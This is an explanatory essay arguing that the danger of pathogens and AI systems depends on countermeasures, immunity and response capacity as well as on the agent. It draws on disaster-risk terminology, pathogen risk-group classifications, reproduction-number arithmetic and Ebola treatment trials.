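# How countermeasures and institutions determine the danger of pathogens and AI systems

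## Hazard, risk and countermeasures

Vaccines, hospitals, software updates and emergency services all affect how much harm a pathogen or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Studying only the agent (the pathogen or AI model under assessment) therefore reveals only part of how dangerous it is. Tests on a virus can establish how it spreads between laboratory animals and what it does to their lungs, but not how many people will die of it, since that depends on who has immunity, who reaches a doctor and how soon. People usually talk of a deadly virus or a dangerous model as if the danger depended on the agent alone. Laboratories and AI companies do the same to some extent, because they examine the microbe or the model and then give it a grade or compare it with a limit.

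### Terms from disaster planning

People who plan for floods and earthquakes have long had to distinguish hazard from risk, and their terms also work well for pathogens and AI systems. The UN General Assembly adopted a standard set of these terms in February 2017. It defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. *Exposure* is the presence of people, housing or other assets where the hazard can strike, and planners can measure it by counting them. They would count the people a virus can reach, or the machines running the program that malicious software attacks.

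*Vulnerability* is how susceptible those people or machines are to harm once the hazard reaches them. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it by the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that increase a community's or system's susceptibility. An old population, for example, is more vulnerable to influenza than a young one.

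A *countermeasure* is anything outside the agent that prevents or reduces its harm, such as a vaccine, a drug, a software fix or a rule that makes DNA manufacturers screen their orders. *Response capacity* is a society's ability to detect a threat, deliver countermeasures and recover. A society can have a countermeasure without the capacity to deliver it. A drug in a warehouse helps nobody until drivers, clinics and nurses get it to patients. The United Nations uses a nearly equivalent term, *coping capacity*, for the ability of people and organisations to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. This capacity needs upkeep in normal times as well as during disasters.

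The UN defines disaster *risk* as the potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". *Residual risk* is what remains once effective measures are in place, so even a well-protected country needs emergency services.

Vulnerability and capacity are hard to separate. A town's lack of a hospital could count as vulnerability or as low capacity, and an assessor who records it under both headings counts it twice. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they adapted the two concepts to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but they rejected this definition, though precise, as too hard to put into practice. The arithmetic below still needs it. The definition is workable for many diseases,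 because doctors recorded what the disease did before a treatment existed. It is much harder to apply to an attack on a power grid, because nobody has observed one in which engineers did not respond.

Writers on technology make a related point with the word *sociotechnical*, which describes something that arises from a technology together with the people and institutions around it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency that is now under revision, applies the word to AI, stating that risks can emerge from technical features combined with who operates a system, how they use it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the social setting. Crawford (2023), an essayist on technological progress, holds that safety is not inherent in a technology but depends on the social system around it, including law and culture. Yet Crawford's own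 four-level scale, which the essay acknowledges is oversimplified, still places the most dangerous pathogens "arguably" at the least safe level, regardless of the society they might meet.

### Disasters as partly social events

The idea that societies help to make their own catastrophes goes back at least to the earthquake and tsunami that destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755. Rousseau wrote to Voltaire afterwards that the city's dense population had added to the toll. Chmutina and von Meding (2019) begin their account of the argument there in *A Dilemma of Language*. The seminal modern article is *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* (1976), by Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner. They attributed the growing toll of disasters to the growing vulnerability of populations, especially poor ones, rather than to changes in the earth or the weather. Chmutina and von Meding acknowledge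 that others had made similar arguments earlier.

Chmutina and von Meding's main example is the 2015 Gorkha earthquake in Nepal, which killed over 9,000 people and did more than $10 billion of damage. Stronger earthquakes elsewhere often do less harm, and an earthquake in an uninhabited area is not a disaster. The geographer Harold Brookfield objected in 1999 to neglecting geophysical change and putting all the blame on human forces. Chmutina and von Meding reply that they do not take this position and have not seen anyone take it. Their reply seems right, and it is consistent with a modest version of the thesis, that both the hazard and the society it strikes matter.

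Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, divided reported deaths from weather disasters between 1980 and 2016 by the number of people living near each event. This gives a death rate per person exposed, which removes the effect of population growth. The average rate fell more than sixfold between the 1980s and 2007–2016, though at the end of the period it was still 4.4 times as high in poorer countries as in richer ones. The rise in vulnerability that worried O'Keefe and colleagues in their 1976 article therefore did not continue, at least for weather disasters. But the seemingly large role of social conditions in the death toll is now better supported, since a fall of that size is hard to explain by weaker storms.

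The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the disaster database gives the centre of each event but not the area affected. Formetta and Feyen therefore drew circles with radii of 50 to 400 kilometres and counted the people inside. The downward trend held for every radius. Reporting also improved over the period, and if the database includes more small disasters from later decades as a result, that alone would lower the typical death rate.

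A second dataset separates vulnerability from exposure more clearly. B. B. Cael, a geophysicist, analysed nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and temperature extremes since 1988. According to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, floods and storms in Asia became less frequent and less deadly, which saved about 350,000 lives on a conservative estimate. Cael considers development, better infrastructure, early warnings and more effective emergency response the most plausible explanation, but the pattern of deaths alone cannot establish the cause. In Africa, deadly floods and storms became more frequent. The main reason appears to be that more people now live on land that floods.

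In this tradition, Chmutina and von Meding write that a disaster can be prevented but a hazard cannot. This holds for earthquakes but does not transfer to AI systems and pathogens. People build AI models, and laboratories can make or modify pathogens, so the hazard itself is partly a matter of choice.

### Expected harm as a product

The usual shorthand, as on PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page of the UN disaster office's information site, is that risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Response has no term of its own there. Giving it one produces:

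**expected harm = p × N × h × u**

Here *p* is the chance that a harmful event happens in a given period, *N* is the number of people exposed, *h* is the average harm to each of them if nobody responds, and *u* is the share of that harm that the response fails to prevent. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and if one is close to zero, the sizes of the others hardly matter. Studying the agent alone helps mostly with estimating *h*, somewhat with *p*, and little with *u*.

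Two invented diseases show how much can hang on that last factor. Suppose each infects 100,000 people, so that *p* and *N* are the same for both. Disease A kills 30% of patients who go untreated, and treatment prevents 90% of deaths among those who get it. Disease B kills 10%, and no treatment exists. For B, *u* is 1 and the death rate stays at 10%. For A, *u* depends on coverage, the share *c* of patients who get the treatment:

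**death rate of A = 0.30 × (1 − 0.9c)**

At 90% coverage, the treatment averts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the deaths, which lowers the death rate from 30% to 5.7%. At 50% coverage, it averts 45% of the deaths, which lowers the rate to 16.5%.

| Share of A's patients who get treatment | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Deadlier disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 10,000 | A |
| 50% | 16,500 | 10,000 | A |
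| 74% | about 10,000 | 10,000 | about equal |
| 90% | 5,700 | 10,000 | B |
| 100% | 3,000 | 10,000 | B |

A's death rate equals B's when 0.30 × (1 − 0.9*c*) = 0.10, so 1 − 0.9*c* is one third and the coverage *c* at the crossing point is about 0.74. A is the worse disease for the country below that coverage and B is worse above it, even though neither microbe has changed.

National averages can hide the reversal. If a country treats 90% of A's patients overall but only 50% in a remote province, A is less deadly than B nationally but deadlier in the province. The quality of treatment also matters. If late diagnosis cut the treatment's effect from 90% to below about 67%, A would stay above B's 10% even if every patient were treated.

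A is still the more dangerous microbe in the sense that, with no response at all, it kills three times as many people. This matters especially for a place whose clinics might close, but the microbe's own danger is hard to measure separately from the effects of treatment. UNDRR's *Hazard*, the companion entry in the UN glossary, lists the case fatality rate (the share of identified cases who die) among the characteristics of the pathogen, along with infectiousness and incubation period. Yet an epidemiologist who measured that rate for Disease A would get 5.7% in one country and 16.5% in another, because the rate also depends on hospital care.

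The product also treats its four factors as separate, although in practice they can affect one another. A treatment that makes patients less infectious lowers *N* as well as *u*, and good defences may deter an attacker, which lowers *p*. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) allows for some of this. It borrows a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, in which response is a fourth determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Responses in that scheme include preventive measures, which change how likely a harmful event is.

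### How laboratories and AI companies test an agent

Specialists assess a pathogen by how severe a disease it causes, how small a dose can cause it, whether it travels by air, blood or food, how long it survives on surfaces and which species it infects. The evidence comes from patient records, animal experiments, cell cultures and reports of past laboratory accidents. Expert bodies use this evidence, and consider whether prevention or treatment is available, to place the microbe in one of four risk groups. A laboratory then assesses the work it plans to do with the microbe. Growing litres of a bacterium and spinning it in a centrifuge, which can throw fine droplets into the air, calls for more protection than testing one blood sample for the same bacterium. The laboratory's assessment leads to a biosafety level, also numbered from 1 to 4, which describes the practices and the facility rather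 than the microbe.

An AI company lists the harms it fears, typically including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tests whether a model could contribute to them. The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score, such as a virology exam or a collection of programs with security flaws to exploit. Uplift studies cost more. Researchers recruit participants, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a task. For cyberattacks, testers also build cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. They may first switch off the model's trained refusals to learn what it could do for someone who got around them. The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy calls for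 stronger safeguards.

These tests measure less than their names suggest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. It argues that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and are poor measures of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Benchmark results are also less informative when models reach the top of the scale or recognise that they are being tested. Cyber ranges come closer to real conditions, but they include only the defences that the testers chose to build.

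One approach to estimating risk from capability, reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, starts with historical data on attacks without AI. Analysts then estimate how far a model changes the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a success. Test scores inform these estimates, but much of the rest depends on expert judgement. Records of unassisted attacks will become scarce as attackers take up AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, and Jackson and colleagues expect that uplift studies with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate what AI adds. The same problem arises in medicine, where nobody can observe the 30% once every patient with Disease A gets treatment.

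## How pathogen classifications count available treatment

The committees that assign pathogens to risk groups take available prevention and treatment into account, rather than estimating what a disease would do without treatment. A microbe's risk group therefore partly reflects what medicine could do about the disease when the committee last reviewed it.

### The wording of the four groups

The World Health Organization (WHO), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the European Union, China, and Australia and New Zealand (which share a standard) classify pathogens by roughly the same criteria: how severe the disease is, how readily it spreads, and whether prevention or treatment is available. The WHO, the NIH and the European Union each define four groups, from group 1 for microbes unlikely to make a healthy person ill to group 4 for the most dangerous. China numbers its four groups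 in reverse. Tian and Zheng (2014) compare these definitions in *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, reversing the Chinese order to match the others. Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues (2019) give the Australian and New Zealand standard in *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research*.

The main difference between group 2 and group 3 is severity. A group 2 microbe can make people ill, but it either rarely causes serious disease or poses only a modest hazard to laboratory staff. The schemes differ on whether group 3 microbes spread easily between people. WHO's 2004 laboratory manual defines a group 3 microbe as one that does not ordinarily pass from one person to another, and NIH likewise describes the risk to the community as low. The EU and China allow for group 3 microbes that spread through a population.

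The clauses on prevention and treatment run as follows, with China's groups renumbered to match the others:

| Scheme | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (2004) | Available | Available | Not usually available |
| NIH | Often available | May be available | Not usually available |
| EU | Usually available | Usually available | Usually not available |
| Australia and New Zealand | Available | Usually available | Not usually available |
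| China | Available | No mention | No mention |

In most schemes, groups 2 and 3 have almost the same clause about available treatment, so a new drug alone does not qualify a microbe to move from group 3 to group 2. A new drug matters most at the boundary between groups 3 and 4. China's definition of the top group does not mention treatment, but it includes microbes not yet found in China, a criterion that also depends on the country and not on the microbe itself.

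Committees leave out much else that affects harm. *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, does not consider pregnancy, weak immunity or existing illness, and the EU's list also assumes healthy workers. In the product of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, committees fix vulnerability at that of a healthy adult and record response only as "available" or "not available". A drug that reaches half of patients therefore counts the same as one that reaches nine in ten. That difference determined whether the invented Disease A was deadlier than Disease B.

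Classifications sometimes also count immunity in the population. The British list puts seasonal human influenza in group 2, with a note that the population has some immunity to it. It puts the 1918 and 1957 pandemic strains in group 3 because people today have little immunity to them. Antiviral drugs exist for these older strains too, so the difference in group comes from immunity rather than available treatment.

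Some specialists describe a risk group as a property of the microbe. *Tackling Biological Risk in the Workplace* (Durando, Dini and colleagues, 2019), which summarises Italian law, counts "neutralizability" among a microbe's intrinsic characteristics. This is partly right, because a bacterium's sensitivity to an antibiotic is a fact about the bacterium. But treatment also depends on someone having discovered the antibiotic and on a factory continuing to make it.

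### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety levels apply to the laboratory, not the microbe. Level 2 adds restricted access and safety cabinets to ordinary good practice. At level 3, air flows inward and filters clean the exhaust, so that an accident inside does not contaminate the outside. Level 4 adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. (The AI company Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scale.)

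NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* shows how American laboratories get from a risk group to a biosafety level. The institution's biosafety committee starts with the risk group of the parent organism. Before setting the level, it considers how the experiment will change the organism, including any genetic change that could make it less susceptible to drugs or vaccines, and whether the work involves animals, large volumes or fine airborne droplets. The biosafety level usually has the same number as the risk group, but the committee can set it higher or, for some kinds of experiment, lower. Countermeasures can therefore affect the level both through the risk group and through the assessment of the experiment.

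Britain ties the two scales more closely. Its regulations match each hazard group, the British name for a risk group, to a containment level of the same number. The exceptions are mostly group 3 microbes that do not normally infect people through the air, such as HIV and hepatitis B. Laboratories may drop some of the physical barriers for these microbes but must keep the same standard of training and supervision.

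### One microbe in several groups

Authorities can put the same microbe in different risk groups because their definitions differ and their committees judge the same evidence differently. In the lists that Tian and Zheng compared, eastern equine encephalitis virus was in group 2 for NIH, group 3 for the EU and the top group in China. The anthrax bacterium was in group 2 for NIH and group 3 for the EU. Yellow fever virus, for which a good vaccine has existed since the 1930s, was in group 3 for NIH and the EU but in China's top group.

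NIH placed the tick-borne viruses that cause Kyasanur Forest disease and Omsk haemorrhagic fever in group 4, and the EU placed them in group 3. Britain moved both down to group 3 in 2023, along with Far Eastern tick-borne encephalitis virus, after what HSE calls updated advice on available vaccines. This is the clearest case of a countermeasure changing a grade, because HSE gives no other reason. But officials disagree about which vaccines exist. The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) puts a V beside each microbe that has an effective vaccine. Omsk virus has no V, but the British list records a vaccine as available.

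A vaccine does not always lower the grade. The EU list marks smallpox virus with a V, for an available vaccine, but still places it in group 4. Britain also keeps Zaire ebolavirus in group 4, although European and US regulators approved a vaccine against it in 2019 and the US approved two antibody treatments in 2020. Both decisions are defensible, since the diseases are severe and few people have immunity. They also show that the treatment clause is one consideration among several and that committees have some freedom in weighing it.

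### The case for moving *Orientia* to group 2

*Orientia tsutsugamushi* is a bacterium that mites pass to people, mainly in Asia and the Pacific. It causes scrub typhus, a fever that can be serious but responds to common antibiotics such as doxycycline. Most countries that classify the bacterium put it in risk group 3. Blacksell and colleagues argue for group 2, because the disease is treatable and does not spread from person to person. They suspect that the bacterium was put in the higher group partly because it is related to more dangerous bacteria that the US once regulated as potential weapons.

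Blacksell and colleagues' argument is only partly convincing. Treatment is usually available for group 3 microbes too, so being treatable does not rule a microbe out of that group. Their argument from spread, which they call the key difference between the groups, is good under the EU and British definitions. But a serious, treatable disease that does not ordinarily spread between people fits WHO's 2004 description of group 3 almost exactly, and NIH's wording is similar. Under those two definitions, they would have to show that scrub typhus is rarely serious, which they do not attempt. Britain kept the bacterium in group 3 in the 2023 and 2026 editions of its classification.

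Blacksell and colleagues are more persuasive about laboratories. They would set the precautions according to the work, whereas many administrators assume that a group 3 microbe always requires a level 3 laboratory. Such a laboratory is expensive to build and uses a lot of electricity because it cannot recirculate its air. Under their proposal, growing up to 100 millilitres of a dilute culture would need only level 2 with a safety cabinet, while producing more than half a litre of concentrated bacteria might need level 3. They note that nobody had reported a laboratory infection with scrub typhus for nearly 20 years.

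Many countries where scrub typhus is common had few biosafety rules of their own and adopted American or British ones, often because foreign donors required it. Blacksell and colleagues think that requiring biosafety level 3 laboratories has probably held back research on the disease, including work on a vaccine. If so, a cautious classification can delay the countermeasures that would justify a lower one.

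### SARS-CoV-2 from group 3 to group 2

The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739* (2020) put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in group 3. Under the EU's definition, a vaccine or effective treatment is usually available for group 3 pathogens, but the Commission acknowledged that neither existed for SARS-CoV-2. Eurofound's *Update to the biological agents directive to include SARS-CoV-2* (2020) reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wanted the virus in group 4. Some members of the European Parliament also objected, but its employment committee rejected their objection by 35 votes to 5, with 15 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Employment MEPs reach consensus with Commission on workers’ health and safety*.

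The Commission replied that workers would have the same protection in either group, according to EUROGIP (2020), a French body concerned with workplace injuries. That may be true in a hospital or a meat plant, but putting the virus in group 4 would probably have confined research on the live virus to a few level 4 laboratories during the pandemic. The Commission also allowed diagnostic work that did not grow the virus at level 2, and said this was to keep enough testing capacity. So the rules for handling the virus affected the response to the pandemic, and the need for that response also influenced the rules.

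In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended biosafety level 3 for SARS-CoV-2 in May 2020, and NIH advised committees to treat the virus as risk group 3. Both withdrew that advice in December 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). NIH's guidelines place coronaviruses in group 2 by default, so SARS-CoV-2 moved there when the temporary advice ended. The original SARS virus and MERS stayed in group 3 because the guidelines list them as exceptions.

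NIH attributes the change to a review of population immunity, the availability of medical countermeasures and new information about the virus. The first two concern people and medicine, yet UCLA (2025), in its guidance on the same change, told researchers that a risk group reflects the agent's intrinsic risk. NIH does not state how much weight each reason had, so it is unclear whether vaccines and drugs alone would have lowered the grade.

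Britain followed in March 2026, moving the virus from group 3 to group 2 and setting out the circumstances in which its advisers would reconsider the decision. The EU appears to have kept it in group 3. Vaccines came into use in December 2020, four years before the American change and more than five years before the British one.

After the change of grade, laboratories could still set stricter rules. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) allows level 2 with extra precautions for cell culture work but keeps experiments on live animals at level 3, above NIH's minimum.

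### Treatment that exists elsewhere

A national grade can also be wrong for a particular place. Under NIH's definition of group 3, a treatment "may be available". In *Assessing and managing the risks of COVID-19 in the workplace*, Zisook, Monnot and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a treatment available somewhere in the world may still be missing locally. They suggested that employers consider which group suited SARS-CoV-2 at the national, state, regional and city levels.

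WHO had recognised the problem years earlier. Its 2004 manual told countries to draw up their own graded lists of microbes, taking into account immunity in the local population and the local availability of vaccines and treatment. WHO never published such a list itself. In practice, as with scrub typhus, many countries borrowed a list written elsewhere, along with the assumptions behind it about which drugs were available.

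City-level grades would be hard to administer because treatment supplies can change within weeks, faster than anyone can rebuild a laboratory. It seems better to keep the grade national and have each laboratory assess whether an infected worker could get the treatment in time. This is closer to what WHO now recommends.

### From fixed grades to case-by-case assessment

In the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in December 2020, WHO stopped using risk groups and the four biosafety levels as the basis for choosing precautions. A laboratory now works through five steps:

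1. It gathers information about the microbe, the procedures, the equipment, the staff and the surroundings.
2. It judges how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, and combines the two into a rating. A lack of effective prevention or treatment makes the consequences worse, as does a large susceptible population.
3. It decides how much risk is acceptable and plans how to get below that, given its resources and national law.
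4. It chooses the precautions, checks that the residual risk is acceptable, and puts them in place before work starts.
5. It reviews the assessment regularly, and whenever the work or the knowledge about the microbe changes.

Most work needs only core requirements. Riskier work needs what WHO calls heightened control measures, which a laboratory chooses to suit the particular danger, and only the most dangerous work needs maximum containment. The same microbe can fall under different tiers depending on what people are doing with it. WHO applied this approach to SARS-CoV-2 in January 2021, when it told every laboratory to make its own assessment.

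The sixth edition of the American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, also dates from 2020 but changed less. CDC and NIH kept the four biosafety levels and the recommendations for individual microbes. The manual describes six steps, starting with the laboratory identifying the hazards of the microbe. The laboratory then identifies the hazards of the procedure and chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions. Before work begins, it reviews these choices with a biosafety professional and other experts. It then keeps checking staff skills and the condition of equipment, and regularly revisits the whole plan.

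A laboratory considers available treatment in the first step of the assessment, along with other facts about the microbe and the disease, and chooses a biosafety level only in the third. Under the older practice that Blacksell and colleagues criticise, laboratories looked up the pathogen's risk group and adopted the biosafety level with the same number, without further assessment.

### Poliovirus and the effect of eradication

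Polio has a cheap and effective vaccine, which the British and EU lists both record, but laboratories now have to handle the virus more strictly than before.

The reason is the success of vaccination. While polio was common, one more infection from a laboratory made little difference. Once a type of the virus has disappeared from nature, a leak could bring it back, and the number of children who have never been exposed to it grows every year. WHO certified the end of wild type 2 in 2015 and of wild type 3 in 2019. Under WHO's containment plan, countries find out which laboratories hold the virus, laboratories destroy or hand over what they do not need, and a few certified facilities keep the rest.

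Britain had already raised poliovirus type 2 from group 2 to group 3 in an earlier edition of HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents*, to meet the expectations of the polio eradication programme. The EU did the same in 2019, citing WHO's plan in a footnote, but left types 1 and 3 in group 2. Britain raised those two to group 3 in 2026.

Britain classifies the weakened type 1 and type 3 strains in the oral polio vaccine, known as Sabin strains, in group 2. It puts the type 2 Sabin strain in group 3, with its wild relative. Countries stopped using the type 2 strain in routine vaccination in 2016, and a weakened virus that spreads among unprotected children can regain its ability to paralyse. The grade of a vaccine strain therefore depends partly on whether health services still give it to children.

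### Biodefence lists

Governments use other lists to prepare for deliberate attacks. CDC published the American list in 1999. Category A contains the highest-priority agents, such as anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. They spread easily or are easy to release, kill many of those infected, could cause panic, and require special preparation by health services. Category B agents are somewhat harder to spread and kill fewer people, but still require better diagnosis and surveillance. Category C covers emerging pathogens, such as Nipah virus, that somebody might engineer for mass release.

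Laboratory committees and CDC assess anthrax for different purposes. A committee considers whether a treatment exists for one infected technician. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and antibiotics work if patients get them early, so a modest laboratory grade makes sense. CDC had to consider whether hospitals could treat everyone at once if an attacker released spores over a city and thousands of people needed antibiotics within days.

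The discovery of a drug can lower a pathogen's risk group. Category A works differently, because listing an agent there is a reason to buy and stockpile the drug. Removing the agent once the stockpile is full would take away the reason to restock. The category is therefore a poor guide to how much danger remains after a country has prepared.

An EU scheme that Tian and Zheng describe handles treatment by arithmetic:

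**T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C**

*T* is the threat and *B* is a base score that includes how common the disease is in Europe. *M* stands for mortality, *A* for spread by aerosol, *D* for spread between people, *Tr* for available drugs and vaccines, and *C* for how easily somebody could produce the agent. The formula subtracts *Tr* from the bracketed product. Suppose one agent scores 100 on that product, another scores 10, and each has a treatment worth 5 points. Ignoring *C*, the first falls to 95 and the second to 5. Treatment therefore lowers the first threat by 5% and the second by half, even if it saves the same share of patients. Multiplying by the share of harm that the response fails to prevent, as in the expected-harm product, avoids this inconsistency.

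### The defence of fixed lists

Fixed lists have practical advantages that their critics can underrate. Looking up a microbe is quick, whereas a proper assessment takes time and expertise that a small hospital laboratory may not have. Laboratories in the same country get the same answer. An inspector can check a laboratory's precautions against a published number, which is much easier than judging whether its staff reasoned well. A list also makes it harder for researchers to talk themselves into a convenient answer about their own work. HSE, for example, requires laboratories to agree their assessment with it before regrading a weakened strain locally, unless it has already published guidance for the case.

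The weakest claim is that the lists cost little to use. Consulting a list takes little effort, but complying with it may mean building a level 3 laboratory for work that does not need one. The lists are also designed to be cautious. In Britain, anyone unsure which of two groups a new microbe belongs in must choose the higher. This rule is sensible for an unknown virus, but less so for a familiar one whose classification nobody has reviewed since a drug became available.

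Lists make classification uniform within a country but not between countries, which have given eastern equine encephalitis virus three different grades. The strongest claim for lists is that they are easy to audit. An inspector can verify that a laboratory followed the list, but not that the list is up to date, and the update for SARS-CoV-2 took years.

NIH's procedure keeps most of the benefits, because a committee starts from the listed grade and adjusts it to the experiment. But it works only where there is a competent committee. Laboratories without one will keep relying on the grade, so it should be easier to interpret. The committees that set the grades already judge severity, spread and treatment separately before combining them. They could publish the three judgements in separate columns and name the vaccine or drug they relied on. A laboratory in a country that does not stock the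 Kyasanur Forest vaccine would then know that the British grade of 3 depends on having the vaccine.

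## How immunity, medical care and speed of response change a pathogen's harm

News reports and textbooks usually describe a pathogen by how many people each patient infects and what share of patients die. Epidemiologists estimate both numbers from outbreaks in particular populations, so the numbers depend on each population's crowding, past infections, vaccines and hospitals as well as on the microbe.

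### The basic and effective reproduction numbers

The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people that one infectious person infects in a population where everyone is susceptible. If it is above 1, an outbreak can grow, and if it is below 1, the disease tends to die out. Modellers often estimate it from the three quantities that *Infectious Disease Modeling*, a review of the field's methods, lists:

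**R₀ = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious**

Someone who meets 10 people a day, has a 5% chance of infecting each one and stays infectious for 6 days will infect 3 people on average, so the microbe's R₀ is 3. In a village where people meet only 5 others a day, the same microbe has an R₀ of 1.5. According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, Roy Anderson and Robert May, who made R₀ central to planning disease control, wrote that contact rates depend on environmental and social conditions, and that isolating infected children can shorten the period in which they infect others.

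Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R₀ is not a biological constant. They use the example of measles, for which textbooks usually give a range of 12 to 18, but a review of published estimates found values from 3.7 to 203.3. Some of that variation comes from differences between modelling methods, and some from real differences between the places and periods studied.

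The *effective reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each patient infects in the actual population at a given time, with its existing immunity and precautions. Vaccination lowers R but not R₀, because R₀ is defined for a population in which nobody is immune.

### How much vaccination stops an outbreak

Suppose a health service vaccinates a share *c* of the population, and the vaccine protects a share *e* of those people from infection. Then *c* × *e* of the population is protected and 1 − *ce* is still susceptible. A patient who would have infected R₀ people now infects only the susceptible fraction of them:

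**R = R₀ × (1 − ce)**

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which requires 1 − *ce* to be less than 1/R₀. Rearranging gives the coverage needed:

**c > (1 − 1/R₀) ÷ e**

This reduces to Anderson and May's threshold, 1 − 1/R₀, when the vaccine is perfect. With an R₀ of 4 and a vaccine that protects 90% of recipients, the threshold is 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 83%. The table shows five rounds of infection starting from 100 cases, in a population large enough that the disease does not run out of people to infect.

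| Coverage | R | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 102,400 |
| 70% | 1.48 | about 710 |
| 85% | 0.94 | about 73 |

Vaccination at 70% coverage does not stop the outbreak, but it slows it greatly. If the vaccine protected only 70% of recipients, the required coverage would be 107%. Even vaccinating everybody would leave R at 1.2, so the country would also need isolation, masks or some other way to reduce transmission.

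The formula assumes that people mix at random, so a national coverage figure can understate the risk where unvaccinated people live close together. A town with 50% coverage has an R of 2.2 and can have a large outbreak even if the country averages 85%. The *e* in the formula measures protection against infection. A vaccine that only prevents severe illness saves lives without lowering R, so in the expected-harm product it reduces the unprevented share *u* but has little effect on the number exposed, *N*.

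### Virulence as an outcome of host and microbe

The second number, fatality, depends first on the patient's body. For much of the twentieth century, many microbiologists followed Robert Koch in treating virulence, the ability to cause disease, as a fixed trait of the microbe. Others attributed disease mainly to the patient's weak defences. Arturo Casadevall and Liise-anne Pirofski combined the two views in the *damage-response framework* about 25 years ago. *A quarter century with the Pirofski–Casadevall damage response framework* (Nosanchuk, 2025) describes how researchers now use it in teaching and in work on new infections.

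The damage-response framework measures disease by the damage to the host, which can come from the microbe, the host's immune response or both. The basic curve of damage against the strength of the immune response is U-shaped, because a weak response lets the microbe multiply unchecked and one that is too strong injures the patient's own tissue. An infection can be harmless coexistence, colonisation, latency or disease, and the same microbe can move between these states.

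The best-known example comes from the HIV epidemic. The fungus *Pneumocystis jirovecii* lives harmlessly in many healthy people, but it caused lethal pneumonia in patients whose immune systems HIV had damaged. *Manipulation of host response and trajectory of parasite survival* treats this as proof that virulence is not a fixed trait, which seems right for microbes of this kind.

Laboratories need to distinguish microbes that harm healthy people from those that rarely do. Smallpox killed around three in ten unvaccinated people who caught it, including healthy ones, while *Pneumocystis* rarely harms anyone with working immune defences. *What is infectiveness and how is it involved in infection and immunity?* calls labels such as "pathogen" and "non-pathogen" irrelevant, which is too strong for practical purposes. The framework does show that any ranking of microbes assumes some standard host,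 so it matters that the British and EU committees chose a healthy adult worker.

### Ebola deaths and medical care

Medical care also affects how many patients die, and some of the best evidence comes from Ebola. University of Kinshasa researchers pooled 11 studies of 16,413 patients, mostly from West Africa. Homeland Security News Wire's *Analysis of Past Ebola Outbreaks Suggests 54% Death Rate* reports that fatality ranged from 34% to 79% between studies, and averaged 56% in the West African epidemic of 2014–16 and 43% in the Central African outbreaks of 2018–20. The researchers attribute the fall to better organised care and new drugs, but they rate the certainty of the pooled figure of 54% as low because most of the studies were observational and they differed widely.

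The randomised PALM trial gives firmer evidence about drugs. It began in eastern Congo in November 2018, four months after the government declared an outbreak of *Zaire ebolavirus*, the species behind most large Ebola epidemics. According to *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease*, doctors assigned patients in equal proportions to one of four drugs. The trial used ZMapp, an antibody mixture, as the comparison for the antiviral remdesivir and two newer antibody treatments, REGN-EB3 and mAb114. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

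In August 2019, with 681 patients enrolled, the trial's safety board recommended giving all further patients either REGN-EB3 or mAb114, the two newer antibody treatments. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* reports death rates of 34% for REGN-EB3 and 35% for mAb114, compared with 50% for ZMapp and 53% for remdesivir. All four groups had the same virus and were treated in the same centres, so the choice of drug explains the difference. Giving patients REGN-EB3 instead of ZMapp prevented about a third of deaths.

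The benefit depended heavily on how ill patients already were. *The development of broad-spectrum antiviral medical countermeasures to treat viral hemorrhagic fevers* reports these results for patients with less and more virus in their blood:

| Drug | Deaths, less virus | Deaths, more virus |
|---|---|---|
| REGN-EB3 | 9% | 64% |
| mAb114 | 11% | 69% |
| ZMapp | 25% | 85% |
| Remdesivir | 31% | 86% |

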